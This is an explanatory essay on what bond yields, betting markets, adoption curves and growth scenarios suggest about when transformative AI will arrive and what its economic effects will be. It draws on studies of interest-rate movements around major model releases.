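Bond prices are a market baseline for the economy as a whole. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a widely read post that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more. In the usual theory,

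r = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²s²

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The parameter γ says how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and s measures how uncertain growth is, which encourages saving. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong.

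The argument is strongest against confident forecasts. If γ = 1 and impatience, extinction and uncertainty are all zero, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 20% gives a rate of 20%. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is then worth 55 cents today with 2% growth and a quarter of a cent with 20% growth. If investors aren't sure which growth rate to expect, the bond's price is the average of those two values, weighted by the probability they give each.

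| Chance of 20% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but they don't tell us much about whether investors see a 10% or 20% chance of it, because a change in government borrowing could easily hide its effect on rates.

Later work looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result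 held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, but it was not always statistically significant in their other checks.

The fall in rates is surprising, since Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should raise them. Under the equation, an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points (with γ = 2) or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be strange for investors to draw either conclusion from faster AI progress.

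Several economists have proposed reasons why faster growth from AI might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which people own different assets. In his model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. One reason, in Andrews and Farboodi's account, is that the gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to lose. Others suggest that rich households would save most of their gains, or that faster growth would make government debt safer.

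Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed ones, so the total effect of AI news on rates may be small.

Simple arithmetic converts betting odds into probabilities, which are hard to beat as forecasts because traders have already used public information. Bond yields may contain just as much information, but forecasting AI from them requires a structural model, and current models differ on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields.

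### Which method for which outcome

For revenue up to about a year ahead, the latest growth rate is the best starting point. It has been too low twice, but raising it would be risky because growth may already be slowing. A forecaster can do better by asking what customers will be able to buy next year that they can't buy now, because the trend didn't account for new products such as coding agents.

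An S-curve suits AI adoption better than it suits most technology forecasts, because adoption cannot exceed 100% of people, whereas nobody could say how much solar power the world would eventually build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at about 53% of the population within three years of its mass release, faster than the personal computer or the internet, so copying an older technology's curve would have given too slow a forecast. It is harder to forecast how much of their work people will hand over to AI. Oxford Economics reports that more than two-thirds of the companies using AI use it for only a few business functions, and thinks low usage explains the muted effects on productivity and jobs. A forecast of economic effects should therefore start from how much work people hand over, not from the number of users.

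A forecast that total employment will stay near its current level for the next year or two is hard to beat. Forecasts for particular occupations need AI exposure scores and an estimate of how demand responds to lower prices, but that estimate is usually missing.

For growth, 2% per person is a sensible central forecast for the next few years. Further ahead, a single number leaves out too much. Someone who gives an 85% chance to growth of 2% and a 15% chance to growth of 10% has a median forecast of 2% and an average of 3.2%. Both are correct summaries, but a government planning its pensions or debt needs the two scenarios themselves. Past growth rates can supply the first scenario, but only a causal model can supply the second, and the forecaster still has to choose the 15% by judgement.
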